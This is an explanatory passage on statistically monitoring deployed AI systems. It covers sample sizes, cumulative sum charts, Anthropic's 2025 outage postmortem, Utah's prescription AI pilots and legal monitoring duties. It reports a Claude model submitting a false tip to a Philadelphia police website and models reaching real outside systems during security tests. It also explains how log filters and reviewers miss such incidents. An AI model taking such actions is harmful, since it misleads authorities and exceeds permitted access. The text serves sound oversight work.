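Complaints can reveal a rise in the failure rate if there are enough of them. If a service handles 10,000 requests a day with a 2% failure rate, and one in twenty customers who get a bad result complains, the company receives about 70 complaints a week. Chance alone would usually keep the number between 54 and 86. If the failure rate rises to 3%, the company receives about 105, so it would notice within a week. With 100 requests a day, the same rise would take complaints from 0.7 a week to about one, too small a change to notice.

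This works only if customers complain at a steady rate. They may complain more after reading that others have had problems, and they may stop once they have given up on the product.

### How many runs to grade

To estimate the failure rate itself, staff have to grade a random sample of live runs. The sample must include runs that nobody complained about, because a sample of complaints shows what kinds of failure occur but not how often they occur. To tell an old failure rate p₁ from a new rate p₂, the number of graded runs needed in each period is

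n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.85 has the same meaning as in the formula for comparing two versions before release. The table applies the new formula to a service that handles 10,000 requests a day, grades 100 of them, and used to fail 2% of the time:

| New failure rate | Graded runs needed in each period | Days of grading after the change | Extra failures by then |
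|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 13,800 | 138 | 6,900 |
| 3% | 3,800 | 38 | 3,800 |
| 4% | 1,140 | 11 | 2,300 |
| 6% | 370 | 4 | 1,500 |

At two minutes per run, grading 3,800 runs takes about 127 hours. A service with only 50 requests a day needs at least 76 days to collect that many, even if its staff grade every run. By then the company may well have changed the prompt or the model, in which case the comparison no longer describes a single system. A small decline in a low-volume service can therefore go undetected for as long as the service exists.

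A long, stable record reduces the number of runs the company has to grade. If the company already knows that the old rate was 2%, it needs only about 1,750 graded runs from the new period to detect a rise to 3%.

Staff will also look at the results before the 38 days are up. If they run a new test every week at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93% (1 − 0.95^52). The cumulative sum chart, which factories have used since the 1950s, works better for continuous checking. To watch for a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3%, staff start a counter at zero. Every graded failure adds ln(0.03/0.02), or 0.405, and every graded success subtracts 0.0103, but the counter never goes below zero. Each change is the logarithm of the result's probability at a 3% failure rate divided by its probability at 2%. Ten failures in quick succession bring the counter to about 4, which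 can serve as the alarm level.

With that level, the chart detects a rise to 3% after about 1,400 graded runs on average and raises a false alarm about once every 30,000 runs. At 100 graded runs a day, it would take about two weeks to detect the rise and would raise a false alarm roughly every ten months.

An automatic judge can point staff to suspicious runs, but it doesn't replace the random sample. The checker in the earlier example flagged 650 of 10,000 runs and missed 40 failures among the other 9,350. If staff grade 200 of the unflagged runs and find no failures, the 3/n rule still puts the upper limit on the unflagged failure rate at 1.5%, or about 140 missed failures in the 9,350 runs.

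### Three faults that Anthropic's tests missed

In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults made Claude's answers worse for some users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains in unusual detail why the company took so long to find them.

On August 5, Anthropic's systems began misrouting 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on August 29 to how the company distributed requests among its servers made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Some of them were affected more severely because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server.

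A misconfiguration on August 25 caused a different fault. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. Around the same time, new code for choosing the next token exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. The bug sometimes excluded the most probable token.

Anthropic's engineers removed a December 2024 workaround that had been hiding the compiler bug, because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the fault had been dormant and was now elusive. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug behaved differently when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

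Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late August. Its own evaluations had not picked up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Counting failed tool calls and repeated steps might have been more sensitive, because these show up even when Claude recovers and completes the task.

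The small share of affected requests also made detection harder. Anthropic hasn't published failure rates, but suppose that normal requests failed 2% of the time and misrouted ones 20%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate would rise to only 2.14%, and detecting that rise would take about 154,000 graded runs in each period. With 16% misrouted, the overall rate would be 4.9%, and about 625 runs would be enough. Comparing the two types of server directly would take only about 44 graded runs from each (the formula is rough for numbers this small), but staff would have needed a record of which server handled each request and a reason to look at it. Anthropic admits that when complaints spiked on August 29, it did not immediately connect them with that day's change.

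Privacy rules also slowed the investigation, because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken versions more reliably, and has committed to running quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use. It also asks users to keep reporting problems. This is sensible for a company with millions of users, since complaints revealed the decline before the benchmarks did, though not its cause.

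### Finding one bad action in the logs

Sampling works for failures that happen often enough to appear in a sample. A sample will almost never include a single serious action in millions of runs, so the company has to search for it.

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

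This happened in Anthropic's own use of the model, but a customer monitoring an agent would face the same difficulty. Submitting a form is a normal step for an agent that works on websites, and a successful submission produces no error message. To catch a mistaken submission, someone has to read what the agent wrote and know what the form was for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal.

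A search of the logs can also miss incidents because it leaves out the runs that contain them. In July 2026, Anthropic used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real outside systems during security tests, and found three incidents. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search that followed, which covered about 481 million transcripts.

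Nobody could read that many, so Anthropic filtered them in two stages. A simple scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. A filter like this makes a search this large practical, but it finds only problems that leave the signs it scans for. A wrong refund wouldn't involve a suspicious web address, so a company would need a different filter to catch it, perhaps one that compares each payment with the order.

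### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah is letting companies try out medical AI systems under temporary exemptions from state rules. A one-year pilot that ends on October 5, 2027 allows a system from the company Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. Human review becomes lighter as the record grows, in the stages described by ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026):

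| Stage | Patients | Review | Failure rate still possible after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | 3% |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% |
| 3 | No number given | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect | Depends on the number reviewed |

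The last column is calculated with the 3/n rule, counting each patient as one run and assuming that the physicians would recognise every failure. If 500 patients have no serious side effects, the true rate could still be as high as 6 in 1,000. That is probably much too pessimistic for skin creams, which decades of use have shown to be fairly safe, but the pilot's data alone can't show that the rate is lower.

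The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the same schedule. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.

To advance, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time, with no serious adverse events, and the state must approve the change in writing. With 100 patients, this is a loose test of agreement, because a system with a true agreement rate of 93% would still agree on at least 95 of them about 29% of the time.

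The 10% sample in the third stage has a different weakness, which is that it can be too small to reveal errors. If Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, a physician reviews 100 of them. Suppose ten of the 1,000 are wrong and none causes a side effect or an escalation. The sample will miss all ten about a third of the time. At 100 reviews a month, collecting the 3,800 needed to tell a 3% failure rate from 2% would take 38 months, but Utah allows a pilot to run for at most three years, including extensions. Even a doubling of disagreement with physicians, from 4% to 8%, would take about 550 reviews, or five and a half months, to detect. Fewer prescriptions would mean a longer wait, because precision depends on the number of reviews rather than the percentage, so a minimum number of reviews per month would protect patients better than a minimum share.

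### What agreement with physicians measures

Published results are available from Utah's pilot with another company, Doctronic, whose system renews existing prescriptions for 191 drugs. Physicians review every recommendation during the first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months, and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the rest, and at least one of the two considered renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

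The 97% agreement rate is generous because a second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had not approved, which could raise the rate but never lower it. No one rechecked the 91% of cases that the first physician approved, though some of those approvals might have been mistakes. Nolla's first stage avoids this problem by having two physicians independently review every prescription.

However, the 91% agreement rate may understate the system's quality. According to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other, and most disagreements involved mild risks. If physicians differ this often over acceptable renewals, some of the 9% disagreement is ordinary difference of opinion.

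Variation in reviewers' judgments makes drift harder to detect. If reviewers normally object to 9% of renewals, detecting a fault that raises the rate to 10% takes about 13,500 reviews in each period, compared with 3,800 for a rise from 2% to 3%. Clarifying the grading rules could take less work than enlarging the sample. For instance, the rules could separate "this renewal is unsafe" from "I would have asked for a lab result first".

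Utah also changed when Doctronic's system can be given more independence. The original threshold was 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications needs 250 of its own. Under the old rule, a group that made up 5% of prescriptions would have had about 13 reviews. Finding no failures in 13 reviews is compatible with a failure rate as high as 20%, compared with 1.2% for no failures in 250.

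Physicians judged 31% of the system's referrals to a human overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. Approving those cases, about 9% of the total, would raise the renewal rate from 72% to about 81%, but the existing agreement figures don't cover the extra renewals, which the tested version declined to make. The health policy scholar Michelle Mello, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026), similarly warns that once an organization has adopted a system, the vendor may be able to make large changes without the scrutiny that the original version received.

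### Whether reviewers keep catching rare mistakes

Many companies rely on people to catch what automatic checks miss. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of deployed agents depended mainly on human evaluation. Reviewers who almost never find a mistake may stop looking for one.

In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. These rates can't be applied directly to reading prescriptions or draft emails, which is a different task, but mistakes can be even rarer there. A clerk who checks 100 drafts a day from an agent that fails once in 1,000 will come across a mistake only about once every two weeks.

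Improving an agent can reduce uncaught mistakes even if its reviewers become less attentive. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of requests and reviewers catch nine failures in ten, which leaves one uncaught mistake per 1,000 requests. The developer then cuts the failure rate to 0.1%, and the reviewers, who now see few mistakes, catch only seven in ten. That leaves 0.3 uncaught mistakes per 1,000. But if drift later returns the failure rate to 1% while the reviewers are still inattentive, three mistakes per 1,000 get through, three times as many as at the start.

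Testing reviewers with planted mistakes, as before release, would reveal a decline in the share of mistakes they catch. Adding 20 planted mistakes to 1,000 drafts also keeps reviewers alert, because they find mistakes more often. The measurement is rough, since catching 18 of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 68% to 99%. The company therefore has to combine several months of results. Planted mistakes may also be easier to spot than the agent's own.

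In Doctronic's pilot, physicians withheld immediate approval from 9% of the recommended renewals, so they were evidently not approving everything automatically. That figure covers only the first five months, when everyone involved knew the state and the press were watching.

The timing of a human review matters as much as the reviewer's attention. A review before an action can prevent harm, whereas a weekly review may find a bad prescription only after the patient has used it for several days. It therefore makes sense for people to review actions that are hard to undo before the system takes them, and to check a sample of the rest afterwards.

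Narrow permissions limit a system's mistakes even when no one is watching it. Nolla's system can prescribe only a few kinds of cream, and fixed rules block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or severely affected. These limits can't ensure that it chooses the right cream, but they keep it from prescribing a dangerous oral drug. The short runs that Pan and colleagues found in most deployed systems have a similar effect because they leave less work to inspect and less time for an early mistake to spread.

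### Legal duties to monitor

Monitoring is a condition of the exemption for companies in Utah's program. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and requires a plan to limit known and potential risks. Nolla must send the state a safety summary every month and a fuller report every quarter, with agreement rates, escalations and complaints. It must report a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event within 24 hours. Any of these also suspends the system's independence, so physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. State law requires the office to audit companies while their agreements are in force, and outside auditors examine decision logs with patients' identities removed.

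The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has broader rules for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in hiring and credit scoring. Providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use, and must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. Organizations that use these systems must keep the automatic logs for at least six months. The act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

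The incident rules in both places apply to events that somebody has recognised as serious. A rise in ordinary mistakes from 2% to 3% may never produce such an event. The performance data that a company must collect could reveal the rise, but only if the company grades enough runs.
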